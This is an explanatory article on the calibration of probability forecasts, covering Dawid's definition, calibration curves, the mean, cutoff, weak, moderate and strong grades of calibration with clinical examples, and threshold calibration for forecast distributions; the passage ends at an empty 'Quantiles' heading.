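# Well-calibrated probability forecasts: Dawid's definition, the grades of calibration, and expected calibration error

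## What Dawid meant by a well-calibrated forecaster

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1 before anyone knows whether the event will happen. A familiar example is the chance of precipitation, which the National Weather Service in the United States has routinely given the public since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Risk scores for patients or released offenders have the same form. Statisticians judge such forecasts partly by their calibration, which is how closely the announced probabilities match how often the events then happen.

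One event can hardly test a probability, but a long record can. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 percent chance has not made a mistake if it rains. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) imagine a judge who gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. No single false proposition shows that the judge was wrong, but the whole record plainly does. They call the quality this judge lacks calibration, and list older names for it, including "realism", "external validity" and "reliability".

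Much later work starts from the definition of a well-calibrated forecaster that the statistician A. P. Dawid gave in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events they give a probability of 30 percent happen. The same must hold for every other probability simultaneously, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) stresses in restating the condition.

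### The calibration curve

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day every evening. This number is the *forecast probability*. The *outcome* is 1 if it rains the next day and 0 if it doesn't. For any group of days, the *observed frequency* is the share of them on which it rained. If the forecaster said "30 percent" on 80 evenings and it rained the next day 24 times, the observed frequency for that group is 24/80, or 0.3. This matches the forecast probability, so the forecaster has done well at this level.

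A *calibration curve*, which many authors call a reliability diagram, plots observed frequency against forecast probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how to draw one: collect many forecasts with known outcomes, sort them into ranges (such as 0.60 to 0.69), calculate the share of events that happened in each range, and plot that share against the range's average forecast. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the curve is the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. The curve runs below the diagonal where events happen less often than forecast, which psychologists call overconfidence, and above it where they happen more often, which they call underconfidence. The comparison is older than these terms. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes and found that rain had followed only half of the forecasts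 in the top class, 0.80 to 1.00.

Now take a forecaster who has worked for 400 days and has used only four numbers, each on 100 days.

| Forecast probability | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

The calibration curve has four points, with heights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 from left to right, so a line through them is flat, rises steeply between forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, and is flat again. Each point is 0.1 above or below the diagonal. Rain comes more often than announced after forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 and less often than announced after forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8, so neither "overconfident" nor "underconfident" describes this forecaster as a whole. The problem is that the forecaster uses four different probabilities for what are, judging by the frequencies, only two kinds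 of day.

The *Brier score* is another way to judge such a record. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. For the 400 days it is 0.22 (the first hundred, for instance, contain 30 squared errors of 0.64 and 70 of 0.04). Brier's own formula also adds the squared error on "no rain", which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1.

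### The definition, with its windows

The forecaster in the table repeats the same four numbers exactly, which avoids the difficulty of grouping forecasts that differ slightly. Dawid first describes the calibration curve using days on which the forecast was "close to" a given value, and a little later in the paper he defines "close to" precisely.

Number the days and write pᵢ for the forecast probability of rain on day i. Choose a level ω (omega) between 0 and 1, and a tolerance δ (delta) greater than 0. Collect every day on which

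|pᵢ − ω| ≤ δ.

With ω = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, these are the days with forecasts from 0.29 to 0.31. Suppose the forecaster makes infinitely many forecasts in this range. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the share of these days up to day k on which it rained comes close to ω and stays close as k grows. The share need not approach ω exactly, because the forecasts in this range might all have been 0.31, in which case 0.31 is the right frequency. In the long run, the share differs from ω by at most δ.

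To remove this slack, Dawid lets the window narrow. Day i now enters the collection if |pᵢ − ω| ≤ δᵢ, where the tolerances δᵢ shrink to 0 and the tester may choose each one using information available the day before. If this collection is infinite, the share of rainy days in it must converge to ω itself; otherwise, there is no requirement at ω.

Windows are needed when forecasts rarely repeat exactly. A forecaster who uses only multiples of 10% could do without them, but a computer model may give 0.3017 one day and 0.2986 another, and may never repeat a number. Grouping its forecasts by exact value would then put each day in its own group, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1, so any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 would count as miscalibrated.

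Definitions that refer to a whole population of cases, rather than a sequence of days, can in principle avoid windows. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every value v it predicts, the average outcome over the cases with that prediction is v. The difficulty returns when they ask how far an imperfect predictor is from this ideal, because changing a forecast from 60 percent to 59.999 percent should not matter, yet it moves the case into another group. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) keeps Dawid's infinite sequence but requires the calibration error to tend to zero on every subinterval of the scale from 0 to 1, so the tester does not have to choose a schedule for shrinking the windows.

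The 400 days show why the windows must also be narrow. Centre a window on 0.3 and give it a tolerance of 0.15. It catches the 200 days with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4, and on 60 of these it rained, which is 0.3 exactly. A window of the same width around 0.7 catches the other 200 days, with 140 rainy ones, and again the match is perfect. Through these two windows the forecaster looks faultless, because an error of 0.1 in one direction cancels an error of 0.1 in the other. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a window centred on 0.2 the cancelling stops, and the observed frequency is 0.3 where it should be near 0.2. (At 0.3 the narrow window is empty, so the definition has no bearing on that level.)

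### A property of the long run

Even this does not strictly show that the forecaster fails Dawid's definition, because the definition concerns a limit and 400 days are only the beginning of a sequence. Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on Dawid's paper in the same journal issue, complained that Dawid was vague about what finite run of events should persuade anyone that a forecaster is miscalibrated, and added that "no finite initial sequence constrains a limit in any way". Kadane is right about the mathematics. A forecaster could be badly off for ten thousand days and still meet the definition by matching the frequencies ever after, since the effect of the early errors on the averages shrinks towards zero, and one with a spotless record over the same period could become permanently miscalibrated afterwards. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) accepts that the same problem applies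 to limiting frequencies in general. He notes that nobody observes infinitely many tosses of a coin, so even the existence of a limit is an assumption, though the behaviour of long real sequences gives it some support.

The example must therefore assume that the four observed frequencies stay at 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 however long the record runs. Under that assumption, the forecaster is not well calibrated, and any one of the four levels is enough to prove it.

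The 400 days are still evidence without the stipulation. If the forecasts of 0.2 were right, we would expect about 20 rainy days in a hundred, with a standard deviation of 4, so the actual 30 is two and a half standard deviations too high. At 0.4 the expected number is 40 and the standard deviation is 4.9, so 30 is about two standard deviations too low. The upper half of the table mirrors the lower. Any one of these discrepancies could plausibly be bad luck, but all four together would occur by chance in roughly one in 3,000 such records, using the usual chi-squared approximation and treating the days as independent. Dawid recommends this kind of reasoning in practice. He suggests choosing in advance a form of poor calibration over a long stretch that has almost no chance of occurring under the forecaster's own probabilities, and distrusting those probabilities if it occurs. He admits that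 this is close to a classical significance test and that he sees no clear logical principles for settling its details.

### No true probability of rain

People interpret "a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" differently. Dawid recounts a survey in which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase meant. Some took it to mean that three meteorologists in ten expect rain, and some in Amsterdam thought it described the amount of rain. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the standard interpretation among meteorologists is that when the weather is like today's, rain follows on three days in ten.

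Dawid's calibration groups days with the same forecast, whereas that last reading, the meteorologists', groups days with similar weather. A humid evening in August and a cold front in January can belong to the same group because the forecaster said "30 percent" both times. The events can even be of different kinds. Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss calibration for general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The answers to which a person assigns a probability of 0.7 can be well calibrated even if no two of them concern the same subject.

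This is why the definition doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given day, or the repeated trials under constant conditions that the frequency theory of probability needs. Dawid reports that Harry Roberts tried to define such a true probability in 1968, as the limiting frequency of rain across all days that are identical in every relevant respect at the time of the forecast. Dawid doubts that anyone could select these days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection. In his view, a forecast of 0.3 is seldom an estimate of an objective chance and is better regarded as an estimate of the next day's outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A test of calibration only needs to compare the forecasts with these outcomes.

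Two well-calibrated forecasters may disagree about tomorrow. Gopalan and Hu point out that one may give rain a 60 percent chance and the other 30 percent without contradiction, because the days on which the first says 60 percent are a different set from the days on which the second says 30 percent. If there were a true probability of rain tomorrow, at least one of them would have it wrong, but calibration would not show which.

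For Dawid's forecaster, a probability expresses a degree of belief. Degrees of belief are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets accepted on them is certain to lose money. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 is incoherent, because that person would pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays 1. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other. In Kadane's example, a coherent person feels sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day. The main theorem of Dawid's paper nevertheless connects coherence with calibration.

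### Intervals, cutoffs and thresholds

Forecasters also predict quantities, such as tomorrow's highest temperature. They can express their uncertainty with a credible interval, which is a range together with the probability that it will contain the actual value. Dawid's example is a 75 percent probability that the maximum temperature in Denver will be between 63 and 67 °F. His definition extends to 75 percent interval forecasts, which are well calibrated if, in the long run, 75 percent of the intervals contain the actual temperature. The forecaster can change the interval each day, making it wider in unsettled weather, because whether the temperature falls inside it is a yes-or-no event like rain, with a forecast probability that is always 0.75.

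Writers on calibration use the word "threshold" for two different things. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) use it for a level of forecast probability, which they also call a cutoff. Their example is a doctor who hardly cares whether a patient's risk is 73 or 74 percent but cares a great deal whether it is above 80 percent, the level that calls for immediate attention. In *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) use it for a value of the quantity being forecast, such as an amount of rain, and the forecast gives the probability that the quantity will not exceed that value. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) also uses the word for a level that the outcome may or may not exceed.

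Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues use "threshold" in both senses in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (2021). They consider a hospital that schedules a new patient if a current one is likely to leave within three days. They call the three days the "decision threshold", but they also use "threshold" for how high the forecast probability of a stay that short must be for the hospital to act. They also use "cutoff" for the number of days, the reverse of the usage in Rossellini and colleagues. Both they and Henzi and colleagues define a property named threshold calibration, but the two properties are different.

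Here, a *cutoff* is a forecast probability above which someone acts, and a *threshold* is a value of the quantity being forecast. If an organiser moves a concert indoors whenever the probability of a temperature below 20 °C is greater than 0.7, the cutoff is 0.7 and the threshold is 20 °C.

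## From mean calibration to full calibration for yes-or-no events

Dawid's definition requires the forecasts to match the frequencies at every level. A forecaster can fail it and still be right on average. Over the 400 days in the table, for example, the number of rainy days exactly equaled the sum of the forecast probabilities. Statisticians therefore distinguish grades of calibration by how finely they divide the cases before comparing forecasts with outcomes.

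Let p be the forecast probability for a case and Y its outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. E is an average over the population of cases or, for a sequence of days, over the long run. So E[Y] is the overall observed frequency of the event, and E[Y | p ≥ c] is its frequency among the cases with forecasts of at least c.

### Three grades

*Mean calibration* compares only the two overall averages:

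E[Y] = E[p].

The 400 days meet this condition. The four forecasts average 0.5, and it rained on 200 days.

A forecaster can achieve mean calibration without knowing anything about tomorrow. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster could pick ten past days at random each evening and announce the share that were rainy as tomorrow's chance of rain. If those days have no bearing on tomorrow, the forecasts average 0.5, matching the frequency of rain, but it rains half the time whether the forecast is 0.2 or 0.8. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) generalize this example to any forecast made up of a finite random sample from the right distribution, which is correct on average but not case by case. They consider this important in practice because many forecasting methods work by sampling, including weather ensembles and generative neural networks.

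*Cutoff calibration* at a cutoff c makes the same comparison among the cases with forecasts of c or more:

E[Y | p ≥ c] = E[p | p ≥ c].

*Full calibration* makes it separately for every forecast probability that occurs:

E[Y | p] = p.

Full calibration implies cutoff calibration at any c. The observed frequency above the cutoff is a weighted average of the frequencies at the individual levels above it, where each level counts in proportion to its number of cases. If every one of those frequencies equals its forecast, their weighted average is the average forecast. In symbols,

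E[Y | p ≥ c] = E[ E[Y | p] | p ≥ c ] = E[p | p ≥ c].

Cutoff calibration at every cutoff implies mean calibration, because a cutoff of 0 includes all the cases. Calibration at a single higher cutoff is not enough. For example, a forecaster who is right on average when the forecast is 0.5 or more may be badly wrong on the remaining days, and so wrong on average overall.

The next table applies four cutoffs to the forecasts for the 400 days. For the days with forecasts above each cutoff, the last column gives the number of rainy days minus the sum of the forecasts.

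| Cutoff | Days at or above it | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Surplus of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.567 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −10 |

Suppose someone cancels a picnic whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. The forecasts behind the 200 cancellations average 0.7, which matches the frequency of rain, since it rained on 140 of those days, or 70 percent. Someone who cancels only at 0.7 or more acts on forecasts of 0.8, but it rained on just 70 percent of those days. The forecaster is therefore calibrated at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.7 or 0.3, and is not fully calibrated, because the frequency of rain differs from the forecast at all four levels.

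### All the cutoffs together

Calibration at every cutoff is the same requirement as full calibration, even though each cutoff lumps many forecasts together. Subtracting the surpluses at neighbouring cutoffs gives the surplus at a single forecast level, so if the surplus is 0 at every cutoff, it is also 0 at every level. In the surplus column, for example, the surplus is 0 above the cutoff of 0.5 and −10 above the cutoff of 0.7. Only the days with a forecast of 0.6 are in the first group and not in the second, so these days must have a surplus of 10. It rained on 70 of them instead of 60.

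Suppose a forecaster uses finitely many values, v₁ < v₂ < … < vₘ. Let wₖ > 0 be the share of cases with forecast vₖ, and fₖ the observed frequency among them. The surplus per case at or above vₖ is

Sₖ = wₖ(fₖ − vₖ) + wₖ₊₁(fₖ₊₁ − vₖ₊₁) + … + wₘ(fₘ − vₘ).

Cutoff calibration at vₖ means that Sₖ = 0. If it also holds at the next value up, then Sₖ₊₁ = 0, and the difference between the two is

Sₖ − Sₖ₊₁ = wₖ(fₖ − vₖ) = 0,

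so fₖ = vₖ. For the highest value no subtraction is necessary, because Sₘ has only one term. Every level therefore has the right frequency, which is full calibration.

When forecasts can take any value in a range, the subtraction becomes a derivative. The error at forecast z is e(z) = E[Y | p = z] − z. Calibration at every cutoff means that the total error above c, weighted by how often each forecast occurs, is zero for every c. Its derivative with respect to c is therefore also zero. That derivative is −e(c) times the density of forecasts at c, so e(c) is zero wherever the density is positive. This sketch assumes that the error and the density are continuous. Without that assumption, the total error over any interval of forecasts is still zero, because it is the difference between the totals above two cutoffs. The same holds for every set that can be built from intervals, including the set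 where e is positive and the set where e is negative, so both of those sets have probability zero.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, take a derivative in this way to prove that their test of full calibration will detect any miscalibration, given enough data. The first part of the test checks mean calibration, and the second follows the running total of outcomes minus forecasts from the lowest forecast to the highest. They tried it on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, which they had deliberately fitted to only 500 patients and then applied to 23,034 others. The average forecast was within 0.001 of the actual death rate, so the first part found nothing wrong. But the running total rose to a peak at a forecast of 0.232 and then fell. The model underestimated the risk by 0.004 on average below that point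 and overestimated it by 0.086 above it. These errors nearly cancel in the overall average because few patients (about 6 percent, judging by these figures) had forecasts above the peak.

Cutoff calibration is therefore a separate grade only when somebody checks just a few cutoffs, as in the picnic example, or when the errors are small but not zero. In the second case, small errors at all cutoffs do not guarantee small errors at all levels. In the 400-day record, the largest surplus or deficit at any cutoff is 10 days in 400, or 0.025 per day, although each level is off by 0.1. If there were instead 40 equally common levels, all between 0.1 and 0.9, with frequencies alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, each level would be as wrong as before. But neighbouring errors would cancel, and the largest error per day at any cutoff would be 0.1/40, or 0.0025. With more levels it would shrink further.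 Rossellini and colleagues prove that an error measure based on cutoffs can come arbitrarily close to zero while the average gap at individual levels does not.

The calculation weights each group of days by its size. On the few days with the highest forecast, the gap between forecast and frequency is still 0.1, but it adds little to the result because those days are only a fortieth of the record.

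### A weaker condition at each cutoff

Resin and colleagues also give a condition that asks less of the forecasts at a cutoff. For every α (alpha) between 0 and 1,

E[Y | p < α] ≤ α ≤ E[Y | p ≥ α].

Events forecast at α or more must happen at least α of the time, and the rest must happen at most α of the time. If either group is empty, its requirement does not apply. A fully calibrated forecaster meets this condition because the frequency in each group equals the group's average forecast, which is at least α in the first group and below α in the second.

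The forecaster with the 400 days meets the condition at 0.3 and 0.7, where cutoff calibration fails. At 0.7, the frequency of rain is 0.7 in the upper group and 0.433 in the lower. But the condition fails at 0.75, because it rained on only 70 percent of the days with forecasts above that cutoff, and at 0.25, because it rained on 30 percent of the days with forecasts below it.

A forecaster can pass at every α and still be far from fully calibrated. For example, a forecaster might say 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half, when it rains on 10 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. Both forecasts are off by 0.3, but the forecaster passes at every α. The condition detects forecasts that put a group of events on the wrong side of a cutoff, whereas these forecasts are wrong because they are too close to 0.5.

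People can use the condition to judge whether a forecast is worth acting on. Suppose someone acts whenever p ≥ α, where α is the probability at which the expected gain from acting equals the expected loss. On average, acting is the right choice in the upper group if the event happens there at least α of the time, and not acting is the right choice in the lower group if it happens there at most α of the time. When both hold, following the forecast is at least as good as always acting or never acting. With α = 0.75, acting when the event doesn't happen loses three times what acting when it does happen gains. Anyone who followed the forecaster of the 400 days at that cutoff would gain 70 units on rainy days and lose 90 on dry ones, and would have done better never to act. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why a fully calibrated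 medical model does no harm overall in this sense. It adds that full calibration is sufficient for this but not necessary, and the timid forecaster is an example.

### The four grades used in medicine

Medical statisticians grade calibration differently. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) describe four increasingly strict grades for models that estimate a patient's risk: mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration.

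Mean calibration is the property defined above, which medical writers also call calibration-in-the-large. To show that it is insufficient, Van Calster and colleagues point to a model that gives every patient the overall frequency of the disease. The example is not ideal, because such a model is also fully calibrated. All patients receive the same forecast probability, and it matches the frequency of the disease among them. The model's fault is that it doesn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, which is a different property from calibration.

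Weak calibration depends on two numbers, the *calibration intercept* and the *calibration slope*. Both use the logit of a probability, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. To find the slope, a statistician fits the model

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

to the forecasts and outcomes, and reads off b. For the intercept, the statistician fits the model again with b fixed at 1 and reads off a. A model is weakly calibrated if the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

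The slope describes the spread of the forecasts. If the slope is 0.5 and the intercept a is 0, a forecast of 0.9 should have been 0.75 and a forecast of 0.1 should have been 0.25, so the forecasts were too extreme. Overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in its training data, usually has this effect. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts are too close to the middle. The intercept describes the overall level of the forecasts. It is positive when they are too low on average and negative when they are too high.

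A model can have one of these faults without the other. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The slope was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the forecasts was about right. But the intercept was 0.81, meaning the odds of malignancy were typically about 2.2 times as high as the forecasts implied, so a forecast of 0.2 should have been about 0.36. Altogether, the number of malignant tumours was 23 percent higher than the sum of the forecasts.

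Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers developed with 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When they tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so its forecasts were both too high and too extreme. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration. The repairs roughly follow the grades of calibration. Adding a constant to every logit restores mean calibration, and rescaling the logits as well restores weak calibration, but going further generally means refitting the model.

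Weak calibration fits between mean and full calibration for a simple mathematical reason. Provided that the forecasts vary, the usual fitting method (maximum likelihood) gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 exactly when

E[Y − p] = 0 and E[(Y − p) × logit(p)] = 0.

The first equation is mean calibration. The second requires that the errors not rise or fall systematically with the logit of the forecast. A fully calibrated model satisfies both because its errors average zero at every level of p, so they still average zero however the levels are weighted.

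An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not determine the whole calibration curve. Weak calibration, which requires only those two values, neither implies calibration at cutoff 0.5 nor follows from it. The 400-day forecaster is calibrated at cutoff 0.5 but not weakly calibrated, because the intercept is 0 but the slope is about 0.74. Now suppose the observed frequencies after forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 had been 0.25, 0.23, 0.77 and 0.75. The intercept would still be 0 and the slope would be 1.00 to two decimals, so this imaginary record would be weakly calibrated, even though it would rain on 77 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.6. It would not be calibrated at cutoff 0.5, because the forecasts above 0.5 average 0.7 and the frequency of rain after them is 0.76. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 therefore do not establish perfect calibration, although the guide to CalibrationCurves,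 a software package on CRAN (the public archive for the R language), treats them as a sign of it.

Van Calster and colleagues give a second reason for calling this grade weak. A logistic regression model fitted by maximum likelihood always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on the data used to fit it, even if the model is wrong. They simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, and fitted a model that used the biomarker's raw value instead. The calibration curve based on the intercept and slope lay exactly on the diagonal, but a flexible calibration curve did not. The same happened when they left out a strong interaction between two variables. They still recommend reporting the intercept and slope, which need less data than a flexible curve. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without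 it for the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for the flexible curve.

Moderate calibration requires that among patients with the same forecast risk, the observed frequency equal that risk. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* expresses this as P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r for every r, where S is the model's forecast. Moderate calibration is another name for full calibration, the grade that matches Dawid's definition, with a population of patients instead of an infinite sequence of days. Resin and colleagues call it auto-calibration and describe it as the strongest grade consistent with Dawid's 1984 principle that a test of calibration should use only the forecasts and the outcomes.

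The word "moderate" makes Dawid's requirement sound milder than it is. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) notes that some authors even call the same property "weak" calibration. According to Rossellini and colleagues, "weak calibration" has yet another meaning in machine learning, where it requires the errors to nearly cancel under any weighting that changes smoothly with the forecast. A claim that a model is "weakly calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without a formula.

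### Why strong calibration is utopian

Strong calibration requires the right frequency for every combination of the *predictors*, the facts about a patient that the model uses, such as age and blood pressure. If X stands for these facts, the condition is

E[Y | X] = p.

Strong calibration implies moderate calibration by the same averaging argument as before, since each group of patients with the same forecast is made up of such combinations of characteristics. It groups patients by these characteristics rather than by forecast, much as the meteorologists' reading of "30 percent" groups days by weather conditions.

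To show the difference, Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four predictors that each took three values, giving 81 combinations. They tested a model that gave two of the predictors too much weight and the other two too little. The model was moderately calibrated because its calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the frequencies for individual combinations fell on both sides of it. A patient with a forecast of 70 percent could rely on it as the average for everyone with that forecast, but not as the average for patients with the same characteristics.

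For telling patients their own risk, strong calibration would clearly be better, and Van Calster and colleagues say so. It also leads to better decisions. In another of their simulations, correcting a badly calibrated model until it was moderately calibrated removed the harm it did at some cutoffs, but the true model still gave the best results. They call strong calibration utopian because of what it would take to achieve it:

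- The mathematical form of the model must be correct. In reality nobody knows the true form, and there may not be one.
- The estimated coefficients must be free of error, and so must the forecasts that combine them. Even a model of the right form makes forecasts that are too extreme when its makers have little data. In one of the simulations, a correctly specified model fitted to 100 patients had a slope of only 0.80 when tested on 10,000 others.
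- The model must capture every curved effect and every interaction between predictors. This is conceivable with a few predictors that take a few values each, but unrealistic with continuous ones.
- Errors in measuring the predictors distort the coefficients, and these errors may differ from one hospital to another.

Omitting an important predictor is not on the list, because strong calibration concerns only the predictors in the model. Patients with the same values for those predictors may still differ in ways that another measurement would reveal.

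Strong calibration is as hard to check as it is to achieve. With 100 patients spread over 81 combinations, many combinations contain a single patient, too few to estimate a frequency. Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correct model to 10,000 patients and tested it on another 10,000, and the combinations still did not all lie on the diagonal. The combinations came close to it only with 10 million patients for each step. With continuous predictors, there may be as many combinations as patients. Van Calster and colleagues also consider strong calibration a counterproductive goal, because pursuing it encourages researchers to build complicated models that overfit. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration, which they prove guarantees decisions no worse than treating everyone or no one.

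Their contrast between the two grades is a matter of degree, though. A model fitted to limited data can't achieve exact moderate calibration either, and nobody can confirm it in practice when forecasts rarely repeat, as *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* points out. Moderate calibration is easier to check in practice because it requires estimating only one curve, with p as the only variable, whereas strong calibration involves all the predictors together.

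In practice, researchers have to decide how close to perfect calibration is close enough. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) sets limits for all four grades in a simulation, where the true risks are known. A model counts as mean calibrated if its average forecast is within 0.01 of the correct average. For weak calibration, the intercept must also be within 0.1 of 0 and the slope within 0.1 of 1. Moderate calibration adds a limit of 0.015 on the average gap between forecast and frequency, and approximate strong calibration requires 90 percent of the errors to be at most 0.03. When only 3 percent of patients have the event, the study multiplies the limits on probabilities by 0.3, because an error of 0.01 is then large compared with the risk. It also repeats the classification twice, once with all the limits halved and once with them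 doubled.

Each of these grades explicitly includes the conditions of the one before. This is necessary because a higher grade automatically implies a lower one only under exact equality. Once small errors are allowed, the implication depends on how the limits compare. For example, a model whose forecasts are all 0.012 too high has an average gap within the limit for moderate calibration but misses the limit for mean calibration.

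## Threshold calibration when a quantity is forecast

A single probability is enough to forecast rain, but tomorrow's highest temperature can take many values. A forecaster can express all their uncertainty about such a quantity Y with a *distribution function* F. For every threshold t, F(t) is the forecast probability that Y will be at most t. If F(20 °C) is 0.3, the forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that the highest temperature will be 20 °C or less. The function changes from day to day, as the single probability p did.

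For every threshold t, "the quantity is at most t" is a yes-or-no event, to which the forecast distribution F assigns probability F(t). The grades of calibration for yes-or-no events therefore have counterparts for distributions.

### Marginal, threshold and full calibration

*Marginal calibration* is mean calibration at every threshold. Writing P for the observed frequency in the population or the long run,

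P(Y ≤ t) = E[F(t)] for all t.

*Threshold calibration*, which Henzi and colleagues introduced, makes the comparison separately for each value that F(t) takes:

P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for all t.

To check threshold calibration at 20 °C, someone would collect all the days on which F(20 °C) was 0.3 and see whether the temperature stayed at or below 20 °C on 30 percent of them. They would do the same for the other values of F(20 °C), then repeat the check at 21 °C and so on. The forecaster must be fully calibrated for each of these yes-or-no events separately.

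*Full calibration*, or auto-calibration, compares only days with the same distribution from end to end:

P(Y ≤ t | F) = F(t) for all t.

Each grade implies the one before it, by the same averaging argument as for yes-or-no events. Resin and colleagues note that any strictly increasing change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves all three properties.

The random-sample forecast from the previous section is marginally calibrated but not threshold calibrated, even with a sample of one. Suppose that every evening the forecaster picks a past day at random and forecasts its temperature, say 17 °C, for the next day with certainty. F(t) is then 0 below 17 °C and 1 from there upwards. If the climate is stable and the chosen day has no bearing on tomorrow, F(t) equals 1 exactly as often as the temperature is at most t, which is marginal calibration. Threshold calibration would require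 that the next day always stay at or below 18 °C when F(18 °C) is 1. If 40 percent of all days stay at or below 18 °C, the next day does so on only 40 percent of those occasions.

A larger sample reduces the forecast's miscalibration but does not eliminate it. A forecaster who picks ten past days and treats their temperatures as equally likely is certain that tomorrow's temperature will fall between the lowest and the highest of them. But tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks among all eleven temperatures, so it falls outside that range on two days in eleven.

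### A forecast that passes at every threshold

Threshold calibration is a much stricter requirement, but it is still weaker than full calibration. Resin and colleagues show this with an example in which the quantity can only be 1, 2 or 3 and the forecaster uses three distributions. The table presents the example's probabilities as a record of 100 days.

| Forecast | Days | Forecast probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Days with outcome 1, 2, 3 | Observed frequencies |
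|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 30, 24, 6 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |
| B | 20 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2, 4, 14 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
| C | 20 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 8, 2, 10 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

Only the thresholds 1 and 2 need checking, because every outcome is at most 3 and nothing changes between whole numbers. At each threshold, the days fall into two groups by the value of F(t).

| Threshold t | F(t) | Forecasts with this value | Days with outcome at most t | Observed frequency |
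|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 30 of 60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | B and C | 10 of 40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | A and B | 60 of 80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | C | 10 of 20 | 0.50 |

The frequency matches the forecast in all four groups, so the forecaster is threshold calibrated. Forecasts A and B both give outcome 3 a probability of 0.25, but it occurs with frequency 0.10 after A and 0.70 after B. The two errors cancel because A and B have the same value of F(2) and so fall in the same group at that threshold.

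People who use these forecasts for anything other than a single threshold may notice the errors. Someone who needs the average outcome would calculate 1.75 from forecast A and 2.0 from forecast B, but the actual averages are 1.6 and 2.6. The forecasts would also mislead someone who needs the probability of the middle value, 2, as a grower might need the probability of a band of temperatures. Forecasts A and C both give 2 a probability of 0.25, but it occurred on 26 of the 80 days with those forecasts, or 32.5 percent.

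For a yes-or-no event, threshold calibration is equivalent to full calibration. If Y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, F(t) is 0 for thresholds below 0 and 1 for thresholds of 1 or more. In between, it is 1 − p, the forecast probability of a dry day. This number determines all of F, so grouping days by F(t) at those thresholds is the same as grouping them by F. With three possible outcomes, a forecast consists of two numbers, F(1) and F(2), and threshold calibration checks each separately.

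### Quantiles

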